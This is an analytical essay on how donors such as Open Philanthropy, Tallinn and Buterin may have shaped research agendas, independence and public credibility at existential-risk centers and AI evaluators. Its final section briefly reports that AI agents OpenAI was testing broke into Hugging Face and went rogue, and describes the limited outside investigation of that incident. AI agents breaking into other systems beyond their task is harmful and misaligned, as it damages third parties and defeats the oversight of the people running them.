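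The clearest evidence of funders steering research comes from studies of corporate sponsorship. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly about health. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry favored work on things it could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents and found that firms promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence what gets studied.

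None of these studies covers existential-risk centers, and a donor who fears human extinction has different motives from a drug company. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott come closer to the subject by comparing effective altruist philanthropy in neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and examining how its practitioners classify, rank and measure causes. They found "various and contested ambitions to direct knowledge production". This is evidence of what the funders wanted to do, but it doesn't establish how far they changed what researchers studied.

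### Channels of control

A donor can affect a center's work through the terms of a grant, the decision to renew it, or a position inside the organization.

#### Restrictions on projects

A restriction changes the work only if it makes the center spend more on a subject than it would have chosen to. Suppose a center has £1 million of unrestricted money and receives £2 million restricted to AI. If it would have spent £1.8 million of the £3 million total on AI without the restriction, the restriction shifts £200,000. If it would have spent only £500,000, the restriction shifts £1.5 million. The grant terms are the same in both cases, so measuring the effect also requires knowing how the center would have spent the money if it were all unrestricted. The center's earlier budgets and rejected proposals are the best guide to that.

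Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to the Oxford institute was several times larger than the institute's other income, so the institute had little unrestricted money to offset any restriction it disliked. But the award covered AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, which included most of the institute's existing work.

#### Money conditional on hiring

Part of the 2018 award depended on "successful hiring". A donor who can approve or reject each candidate has much more control than one who pays once the university has filled a post. Open Philanthropy doesn't define the phrase in its public description of the award, so readers would need the grant agreement to tell which kind of condition applied.

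The condition seems to have limited the funding. Good Ventures' copy of the award page, last updated in September 2019, lists $12,066,810 as committed. Open Philanthropy's own page, updated until January 2021, lists $12,250,810. The commitment therefore grew by only $184,000 in over a year, a period that includes the start of the faculty's hiring freeze. The university decided whether a post could be filled, even if the donor offered to fund it.

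The university also influenced hiring. Sandberg recalls that in the early years, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so it had to hire people whose work made sense to them. This limited the kind of researcher the institute could employ, whoever was paying.

#### Renewal

A donor can influence research without any written restriction if it will later decide whether to renew the grant. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant for general support, it published the questions it would ask later, including what new staff had produced and how the institute's collaborations with industrial AI laboratories were going. The institute could spend the money as it liked, but its managers knew what the funder would be looking for. Open Philanthropy renewed this support in 2018.

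The person behind a foundation can have the same effect on the foundation's staff. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, says that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, which narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka's organization depended on such grants. The hosts call the episode one-sided and read out a written response from Open Philanthropy. If Habryka is right, applicants had to guess the views of a donor whom the foundation's staff could not easily ask.

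#### Board seats and founders

A donor on a governing board has a vote on the budget and the choice of director, and keeps it after the donations stop. An advisory board usually has no such powers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that Elon Musk sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The seat gave him access to the center's leaders but is weak evidence of control.

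It is hard to test whether a donor influenced a center's research when the donor also founded the center. The founder helped choose the center's purpose before it had any staff, so there is no earlier period to compare. The useful evidence comes later, when researchers want to do something the founder doesn't care about or disagrees with.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, subject by subject

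#### Artificial intelligence

The Oxford institute was interested in AI long before Open Philanthropy funded it. In 1997, eight years before he founded the institute, Bostrom wrote a paper on when advanced AI might arrive. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to the institute in 2016.

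Sandberg says he and his colleagues moved to AI because, by 2010, their research had led them to think human enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. The end of the European Union's funding for enhancement in 2008 may also have made it easier to change subject. Neither explanation involves a donor who wanted work on AI.

Open Philanthropy's own reasons for funding also support the view that it selected researchers who already agreed with it. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and saw more output from Bostrom as a key benefit of the 2017 grant. He also valued the researchers' sympathy with effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record.

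It is less clear whether donors shaped the institute's work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that should control AI. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the institute's program on the subject. According to Open Philanthropy, its general grant that year helped pay for part of the program, and the 2018 award paid to keep and recruit staff. The subject was not new to the institute, which had started a research center on AI strategy in 2016. But the governance program became the institute's largest team, and it could hardly have grown that large on the institute's earlier income.

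#### Biosecurity

Biosecurity is the best candidate for donor influence. The institute covered it from the early years as part of its general work on catastrophes, but set up a dedicated team only after its funding grew. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Piers Millett's post, judged in 2017 that hiring him would meet "a key staffing need" for expertise in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy does not say whether its own staff or the institute first identified the need.

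The publications fit the same pattern. All five papers cited in the biological risk section of Sandberg's final report appeared between 2019 and 2021. The list is selective, so it can't replace a full count, and Covid-19 explains some of the work. Still, the team's main output came after the money for it, and the money seems to have turned a minor interest into a research program.

#### The funder's criticisms and the next award

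In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed several reservations about the institute: its junior researchers had little guidance from senior ones, and it had limited experience of policy and limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology. The largest parts of the award a year later paid for a training program, AI governance staff and biosecurity researchers, which closely match those reservations.

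This suggests donor influence, but the institute also had its own reasons. Sandberg says that it started the training program because job applicants were too focused on narrow topics, and took up governance because a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. The funder and the institute may have noticed the same weaknesses. Early drafts of the 2018 proposal would show whether it included these items before Open Philanthropy commented.

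The institute's staff had reviewed the 2017 page before publication, so they had certainly seen the criticisms when they asked for more money.

#### Insurance and aliens

The clearest case of a funder bringing the institute a topic is its work with the insurer Amlin. Amlin came with a problem about shared catastrophe models, paid for research on it, and got a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it to another Oxford group after the collaboration ended. The institute already had a connection with the industry, through an associate who had started a network to bring scientific expertise on risk to insurers. Still, the project's origin and later transfer are what one would expect if the funder had changed the work.

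The institute's researchers kept publishing about alien civilizations and the far future of the universe while Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. In 2018 Sandberg and two colleagues argued that uncertainty about how life arises makes it hard to rule out that we are alone in the universe. Open Philanthropy's money for macrostrategy could have covered such research, so publishing it did not mean defying the donor. Still, the research shows that Open Philanthropy left room for subjects with no obvious use in policy.

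### Musk's competition for AI safety research

Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute determined the subject of the research but not which projects were chosen. He paid for research on keeping AI safe, and outside experts reviewed the proposals. A researcher could therefore get a grant without pleasing Musk personally, but a proposal on pandemics would not have qualified.

At Oxford, the competition mostly supported existing work, since the institute had employed AI safety researchers for three or four years. Its effect on other applicants is harder to judge, because some of the nearly 300 must already have been working on related problems, while others may have redescribed their research to fit the call.

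One way to find out is to compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost. The two groups' earlier work should be about equally good, so if the winners published much more on AI safety over the next five years, the money probably caused the difference. There were only 37 winners, and few would have been near the cutoff, so this comparison could detect only a large effect. It would also miss the grants' influence on people who changed direction to apply and kept going after they lost.

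Musk probably affected the field more than the centers already working in it. The competition funded a subject that few university departments supported, and gave researchers outside those centers a reason to try it.

### The two Cambridge centers

#### Climate and biodiversity at CSER

The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment was among CSER's funders for 2019 to 2024. In the announcement thanking it, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes called evidence of "unprecedented climate and biodiversity crises" impossible to ignore. That concern clearly matches the foundation's purpose, but the announcement doesn't show whether the research led to the grant or the grant led to the research. It would help to know whether the center first advertised a post on climate or biodiversity before or after it first discussed money with the foundation.

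There is some evidence that the breadth of CSER's research came from its own staff. CSER applied unsuccessfully to the European Research Council for funding for "A New Science of Existential Risk", and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later paid for "A Science of Global Risk". The similar titles suggest that the center had the idea and kept looking for someone to pay for it. CSER also took money from several funders concerned mainly with AI, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If those funders had controlled its agenda, it would have had little reason to make climate so prominent.

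But a varied set of subjects can also result from a varied set of donors. One might pay for AI research, another for ecology and a third for a general project, so that the center's program simply combines its funders' interests. The best measure of how much the center decides for itself is the number of research posts in subjects that no donor had asked for. CSER could count these by matching each post since 2015 with the grant that paid for it.

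#### AI ethics at the Leverhulme center

The Leverhulme Trust's competition had no theme, so academics at Cambridge chose AI themselves, and the trust selected the subject without dictating it.

The Leverhulme center studies present-day questions about AI, such as bias and public trust, as well as long-term risks. CSER, which has more money from donors who fear extinction, keeps to catastrophes. The two centers set out with different purposes, so the money may not explain this difference. The competition for funding may also have encouraged breadth, since a bid judged against proposals from every discipline has to interest people who have never thought about human extinction.

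The two centers collaborate on a program called AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of. Comparing papers that the same researchers in the program wrote under different grants would be fairer, because it would remove many of the differences between the centers. However, researchers may assign each paper to the grant that fits it best.

### Tallinn as donor and director

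Jaan Tallinn has given money to the Future of Life Institute and has sat on its board since the beginning. On an earlier version of its finances page, the institute stated that, "With the exception of Jaan Tallinn", donors do not influence its positions. It also said that its five-member board and internal teams decided those positions.

In the later version, the Future of Life Institute no longer calls Tallinn an exception. It describes him as a past donor who makes board decisions with four other directors, and says that one conflict-of-interest policy covers all five. The next sentence reads "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions", which still implies that Tallinn does. The institute now also says that its teams develop the positions and its board makes sure they fit its mission. That would give each director less say over individual positions, but the institute could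 have changed its wording without changing its practice.

The institute's finances page links to the conflict-of-interest policy but doesn't summarize its rules. The page shows only that the board adopted the policy and that it applies to Tallinn on the same terms as to the other four directors. At American charities, such policies usually require directors to disclose a financial interest in a transaction, leave the discussion and abstain from the vote. These rules work well for transactions such as renting an office from a director.

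They work less well for Tallinn, whose main conflict is his stake in Anthropic. The institute refuses donations from Anthropic and other AI companies, but it campaigns for laws that could raise or lower the value of his shares. A policy that covers only transactions with the institute would let him vote on such a campaign. Anyone who wants to know how far the policy limits him should check three points in its text:

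- whether it covers investments in companies that the institute's campaigns could affect
- whether directors must disclose such investments publicly or only to each other
- whether a director with a conflict must abstain or may vote after disclosing it

If the institute's board decides by simple majority, Tallinn needs two of the other four directors to agree with him. At the Lightcone Foundation, which holds much of the money from Vitalik Buterin's gift, he is one of four voting directors, so he and one other director could block a decision. Counting votes understates the influence of a respected founder and overstates that of a director who always follows the others. Board minutes showing what he proposed and when he was outvoted would be better evidence.

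Tallinn's money now gives him little extra power. Buterin's gift made the institute independent of new donations, so a threat to stop giving would hardly affect it. Tallinn's influence comes from his board seat and his standing with the other directors.

Buterin, by contrast, gave far more than Tallinn, attached no conditions and, according to the institute, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His public objection to the institute's later course makes this believable, because a donor who controlled it would not have needed to object in public. His money did change the work by funding large public campaigns that the institute could not otherwise have afforded, but the directors chose those campaigns.

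### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

The best-known testimony about self-censorship comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, at CSER. In December 2021 they published a critique of the field's most influential way of thinking, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". They described it as a combination of three beliefs:

- It would be good for humans to develop into more capable "posthuman" beings.
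- The best future is the one with the most total well-being, which favors a very large population.
- Protecting that future is an overwhelming moral duty.

Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold all three beliefs and that researchers should not build them into the definition of existential risk. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic decisions about which risks to take.

Cremer and Kemp also noted that Bostrom's approach to existential risk seemed to appeal to key funders, citing the writings of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as an example. This doesn't show that the funders changed anyone's research. Bostrom published the main papers on the approach in 2002, 2003 and 2013, before Open Philanthropy funded his institute. By May 2021, his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a rival framework from 2018 had 24. Much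 of that gap exists because Bostrom's papers had more time to collect citations, as Cremer and Kemp partly concede by calling the comparison imperfect. The approach was already dominant when the large grants arrived, and the grants may have helped it stay dominant.

#### What they were warned of

The paper went through 28 revisions and was read by more than 20 people before publication, according to Kinstler's *The good delusion* (2022). People told Cremer and Kemp that they and their institutions could lose funding because of it, and advised them not to publish. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox, Cremer wrote that some effective altruists feared the paper could put off donors and that her and Kemp's institutions might disappear. The two spent months defending their claims, including their use of the word "elitist".

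In these accounts the warnings came from effective altruists, and neither Cremer nor Kinstler identifies a donor who threatened to withdraw money. The warnings are therefore evidence that people in the field expected donors to punish criticism, as self-censorship requires, but not that donors would have done so.

Later events suggest otherwise. Both researchers published under the names of their institutions, and in November 2022 Kinstler reported that the Oxford institute was paying for Cremer's doctorate, so it evidently did not cut off its critic. Her experience may not be typical, however, because a well-known critic can be harder to punish than an unknown one.

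#### Who replied

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, offered to talk to Cremer. In February 2022 she brought him a list of reforms, including rewards for disagreeing with leaders, reports of conflicts of interest, protection for whistleblowers, less reliance on the movement's own donors, and democratic control of some grants. She says he told her that the leaders' opinions were quite diverse. She also says nobody adopted any of her suggestions.

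Cremer came away with the impression that MacAskill considered the existing process for raising and distributing money rigorous enough. MacAskill disputes this, and told Kinstler that he favored "increasing donor diversity". According to Kinstler, he also said he wanted to support more critical work, and the movement later held a contest for criticism of itself. Neither Cremer's account nor MacAskill's includes a specific change to how donors make grants.

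Kinstler also spoke to many disillusioned people who would not give their names because they feared losing money or jobs. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, denied that it would retaliate.

#### How common self-censorship is

After Cremer's paper with Kemp appeared, she received about a dozen private messages thanking her or admitting to fear. One person claimed to have lost funding after criticizing the system. The anonymous essay *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* describes pressure from superiors and says that several senior figures tried to stop the paper and that few deep critiques receive grants.

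These reports are hard to weigh because people who agree with a critic are more likely to write to her, and anonymous accounts can't be checked, though their writers may have good reason to hide their names. Grantmakers may fund few critiques because they dislike them, because the proposals are weak or because few people apply. A list of rejected applications, with the reviewers' comments, would help distinguish these causes.

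A survey called a list experiment could measure self-censorship without revealing which researchers have censored themselves. It splits researchers at random into two groups. Those in the first group see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. Those in the second see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have dropped a topic because a funder might dislike it". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1, about 20 percent of researchers have dropped a topic for that reason.

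The difficulty is finding enough people. With 50 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so an estimate of 20 percent could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 800 people in each group, and the Oxford institute had around 40 staff at its largest. A survey of the whole field might work, but for a single center, withdrawn drafts, correspondence and confidential interviews with former staff are better evidence.

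### Verdicts on the four centers

The confidence levels below are judgments about the public evidence, and the last column lists the records most likely to change them.

| Center | Verdict | Confidence | Records that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy chose an institute already committed to AI risk. | High | Evidence of donors discussing AI with the institute before 2009 |
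| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy's money shifted the balance of work toward biosecurity and AI governance. | Moderate | Early drafts of the 2018 proposal; staff by subject for each year |
| CSER | Tallinn helped set the original purpose. Whether later donors changed the subjects is unclear. | High on the purpose; low on later donors | The grant behind each research post; dates of the first climate posts |
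| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge academics chose the subject, and the trust selected their plan. | High on the subject; low on later work | The original bid and the trust's comments on it |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn influences positions as a director. Whether he has changed any of them is unknown. | High that he takes part; low on his effect | Board minutes; records of abstentions |
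| Future of Life Institute | Buterin's money expanded the work, but he did not direct it. | Moderate to high | Correspondence from the time of the gift |

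## Judging the effect on independence and public credibility

Most readers of a center's warnings will never see its grant agreements or early drafts. They have to decide how far to trust the warnings from public information, and the name of a rich donor is often the easiest part to find. People who distrust a center because of its donors usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The donor has an interest in a particular conclusion.
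2. The center depends on the donor.
3. Dependence biases the center's findings toward that conclusion.
4. The findings therefore deserve less weight.

### Testing the argument from funding to distrust

A donor can have an interest in a center's findings because of his investments or his beliefs. Someone who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone would look foolish if research he paid for found the danger small, even if he had no money at stake. Either kind of interest applies to only some findings; owning shares in an AI company, for example, gives a donor no reason to care what a center concludes about volcanoes.

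Dependence varies widely among groups with the same donor. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy provided almost all the funding for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It also gave $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 to RAND, a far larger think tank that works mainly for the American government. RAND could survive without that money, but its AI researchers might have found it harder, so the team that wrote the report is the right one to examine.

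The hardest step is establishing whether dependence biases findings. The evidence that donors changed the balance of topics at existential-risk centers is better than the evidence that they changed anyone's conclusions. But a donor can still mislead the public by funding only people who already agree with them. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and a donor funds those 20. Each publishes an honest opinion, but a reader who sees only the funded work finds all 20 in agreement. Agreement among one donor's grantees is poor evidence of what experts generally believe.

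How much weight a biased center's findings should lose depends on what it found. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is real. An independent center would issue a warning in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. A center that leans toward alarm would do so in 95 percent and 60 percent of cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

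| Source | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent center | 50% | 6% |
| Center that leans toward alarm | 28% | 3% |

The leaning center's warning still raises the reader's estimate from 20 to 28 percent, so ignoring it would be a mistake. Its reassurance is stronger evidence than the independent center's, because the leaning center tends to warn. Critics who discount everything a dependent center publishes ignore the evidence from such reassurances.

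#### Whether the source matters at all

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objects to the whole approach in Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He says that the fact that some wealthy people think AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right that who paid for the research doesn't determine whether a claim is true.

The usual reply is that outsiders often can't check the claim. A congressional aide with an afternoon to prepare for a hearing can't repeat a laboratory's experiments or judge a forecast of what AI will do in ten years. She has to judge the people making the claim instead, and their funding is one thing she can learn about them.

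These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one report usually contains both claims that outsiders can check and claims that rest on the researchers' judgment. Any competent person can look for errors in a mathematical proof or a dataset published with its code, so the funder hardly matters. An estimate of the probability of human extinction this century rests on judgment, and readers should apply the discount for funding to claims like that.

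### How readers react to disclosure

Medical researchers have tested how readers respond to learning who funded a study. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder.

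The doctors rated trials as less rigorous when a company had paid for them, with an odds ratio of 0.63 compared with trials that mentioned no funder. They were also less willing to prescribe a drug after a company's trial than after a publicly funded one, with an odds ratio of 0.52. If half the doctors would prescribe the drug after a publicly funded trial, about a third would do so after a company's trial. They trusted company-funded trials less whether or not the trials were rigorous. But rigor affected their judgment more than funding did, and the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one.

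John and colleagues found that disclosing authors' conflicts of interest did not noticeably change journal reviewers' ratings in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019). *Annals of Emergency Medicine* showed authors' full disclosures to a random half of its reviewers. Across 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, the average rating was about 2.7 out of 5 with or without the disclosures.

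The results may differ partly because the reviewers had whole manuscripts to examine, while the doctors had only summaries. People may rely more on the funder's name when they have less other information. Both experiments took place in medicine, where the sponsor often sells the product, so neither shows how much trust an existential-risk center loses by naming a philanthropist as its funder. But they suggest that a center can limit the loss by publishing enough about its methods for readers to judge the work.

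### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

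Critics made two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Several experts funded by Open Philanthropy favored a licensing system for advanced AI, which she expected to protect the companies that could afford to comply. Those companies included OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had granted $30 million, and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, and one of its program officers sat on Anthropic's board.

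Horizon replied that it didn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that other organizations also fund fellows in Congress. But in a document it last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates didn't need to hold any particular worldview.

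The article shows that one donor had paid for access to people who write laws. It contains no example of a fellow changing a bill to suit the donor, and one senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Jack Clark's position also weakens the claim about protecting Anthropic. Clark, one of the company's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, while the researchers with Open Philanthropy money were recommending it. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, however, so the policy suited one company with ties to Open Philanthropy.

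Secrecy hurt the network's credibility more than the grants did. Horizon's director did not answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A RAND researcher who had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because it was not final. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from, which would have answered much of the criticism with little difficulty.

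### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money".

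A difference in opinion about AI between China and the United States can't show that a campaign changed people's views, because the countries also differ in their media, labor markets and recent economic growth, and any of these could affect opinion. A better test would compare opinion before and after a campaign, or between people who saw it and people who didn't.

Adelstein offered a different reason for doubt: most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concerns. This was a fair point in 2025 but is weaker now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that in September 2026 the pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The poll followed the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, so it doesn't show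 that donors' money changed people's minds either.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and believed in the technology's benefits. Roytburg also notes that Open Philanthropy funded technical safety research at AI companies, which makes a plot to turn the public against them less plausible.

Sacks is a venture capitalist with interests of his own. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025) quotes a description of him as shaping technology policy while still working as an investor. Readers who accept the four-step argument should therefore discount his judgment that AI needs little regulation. But the objection about sources applies to him too, because his investments don't make his claims about the donors false. Those claims should be judged against the grant records.

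### Counting the money

The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years listing organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and their donors. Her totals have grown with each edition. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she counted half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. She drew on funders' websites and volunteers' lists of grants, and left out money for nearer-term concerns such as fairness and privacy.

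She later had two totals, $500 million and $883 million. In a post copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she added the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to each to get about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. That step has several problems. The $665 million is the paper value of Buterin's tokens, not what the institute got for them. It also counts money the institute received, while the rest of each total counts grants funders made. The institute later lost some of the money on investments and moved more of it to foundations under largely the same directors.

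In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's tally reached $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, transfers between organizations and projected commitments, so it doesn't measure spending on research or campaigning. Combining these amounts inflates the total. For example, a donor pledges $10 million to a regrantor, which has so far received $6 million and passed it on to a center. The center spends $5 million and gives $1 million to a university. Adding the pledge and both grants produces $17 million, but only $6 million has reached people who do the work.

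A rival tally from the Bull Moose Project was much higher. The group claimed in 2026 that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, which calls the Post's account deceptive. The size of the figure alone makes it suspect. Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, and Forbes India reports that the largest share went to global health. Three health charities received $617 million from them. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes a lot of money for malaria treatment and clean water.

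The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by contrast, puts wealthy donors' spending on persuading elite institutions about AI risk at "hundreds of millions" over a decade. The estimates differ so much partly because they answer different questions. A sound count would follow these rules:

- It would count money actually paid during a stated period, and list pledges separately.
- It would count each dollar once, when it reaches the organization that spends it.
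- It would value donated shares and tokens at what the recipient got for them.
- It would separate technical research, policy work and public campaigns, since only the last is anything like advertising.
- It would divide grants that also cover pandemics or other subjects.

Someone who wants to show that the money distorted public debate also needs to count spending by AI companies and their allies, because even a correct total for one side is little help in judging which side spent more.

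### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A donor with a stake in an AI company might benefit from research that is either too lenient or too alarming about that company. A harsh report could reduce the value of the donor's shares, but alarm could help the donor if it leads to rules that only rich companies can meet or convinces investors that the product is extremely powerful.

In a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, Substack author Bass (2026) combined both worries in a criticism of METR. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic's chief executive had proposed it as an outside evaluator. According to Bass, METR's funders depend on Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, so METR cannot risk hurting the company. He added that the same pool of money pays for journalism that spreads fear of AI, which makes evaluators seem more necessary.

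Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation in its title without verifying it. METR has a policy against taking money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free in testing. It says it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism acknowledged that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but said donors do not control its reporting.

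Bass's theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. Someone who believes it can say METR is protecting the shares if it finds little danger at Anthropic, or feeding the alarm if it finds great danger. The theory also fits both parts of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's own risk report, which criticized the report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

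If donors' shares in Anthropic make evaluators lenient, we would expect them to judge Anthropic less harshly than its rivals for the same conduct. If the shares encourage alarm, we would expect evaluators to overstate dangers across the industry and recommend rules that favor large companies. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, offers a small test of leniency. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, holds a large stake in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that SaferAI has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's ratings three times. The newsletter still objects to the arrangement, arguing that an early investor in a drug company who also funded the company's evaluator would have to disclose the conflict whatever the evaluator found.

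Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that alarm helps AI companies. He says tobacco firms called for more research to delay regulation, while AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. Mowshowitz replies that the companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, which would make no sense if the warnings were marketing. This is some evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument, but companies often restrict what staff may say while their executives promote a message.

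#### What moving the shares changed

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Moskovitz later said that the couple's foundation held all the shares and that they brought the couple no personal benefit. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing groups private investments into general categories, so it doesn't list Anthropic by name.

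The transfer largely removes one motive, personal profit. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves if a grantee's report helps Anthropic. It leaves several other connections in place:

- The couple's philanthropy has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later at up to 0.8 percent of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion by May 2026.
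- Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which recommends almost all of the couple's grants. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.
- Coefficient also hopes for new donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favorite of Anthropic executives, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them whoever owns the shares.
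- Family ties and friendships between the two organizations are the same as before.

The share price alone probably gives a grantee little reason to be lenient toward Anthropic. Suppose a harsh report lowers Anthropic's value by 1 percent. At the May valuation, a 0.8 percent stake loses about $77 million. If the foundation gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, its annual grants fall by $3.9 million, and a center that receives 1 percent of those grants loses $39,000 a year. But the center could lose its whole grant if it annoys the people who decide on its renewal. The stake matters mainly if it affects how those people feel about criticism of Anthropic, and changing who owns the shares does little to change those feelings.

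### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, to investigate the agents' behavior. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

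Moskovitz and Tuna own no stake in OpenAI, and their philanthropy holds shares in its rival Anthropic. If the donors' interests had influenced Redwood, we would expect the report to have been too hard on OpenAI.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, and the main limits favored the company. Three researchers spent six days at its offices, the only place where they could study the agents' logs. OpenAI restricted them mostly to one week of an incident that lasted two months. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that the agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents compromised its systems, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, as complaining that the inquiry covered "arguably not even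 the most important parts".

Redwood and METR took no payment from OpenAI, but they still met the three conditions of resource dependence: they needed access to OpenAI's records, only OpenAI could grant it, and they had no other source. The researchers said in a footnote that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". An evaluator that expects to ask a company for access again has a reason to be polite to it, even if the company doesn't fund the evaluator.

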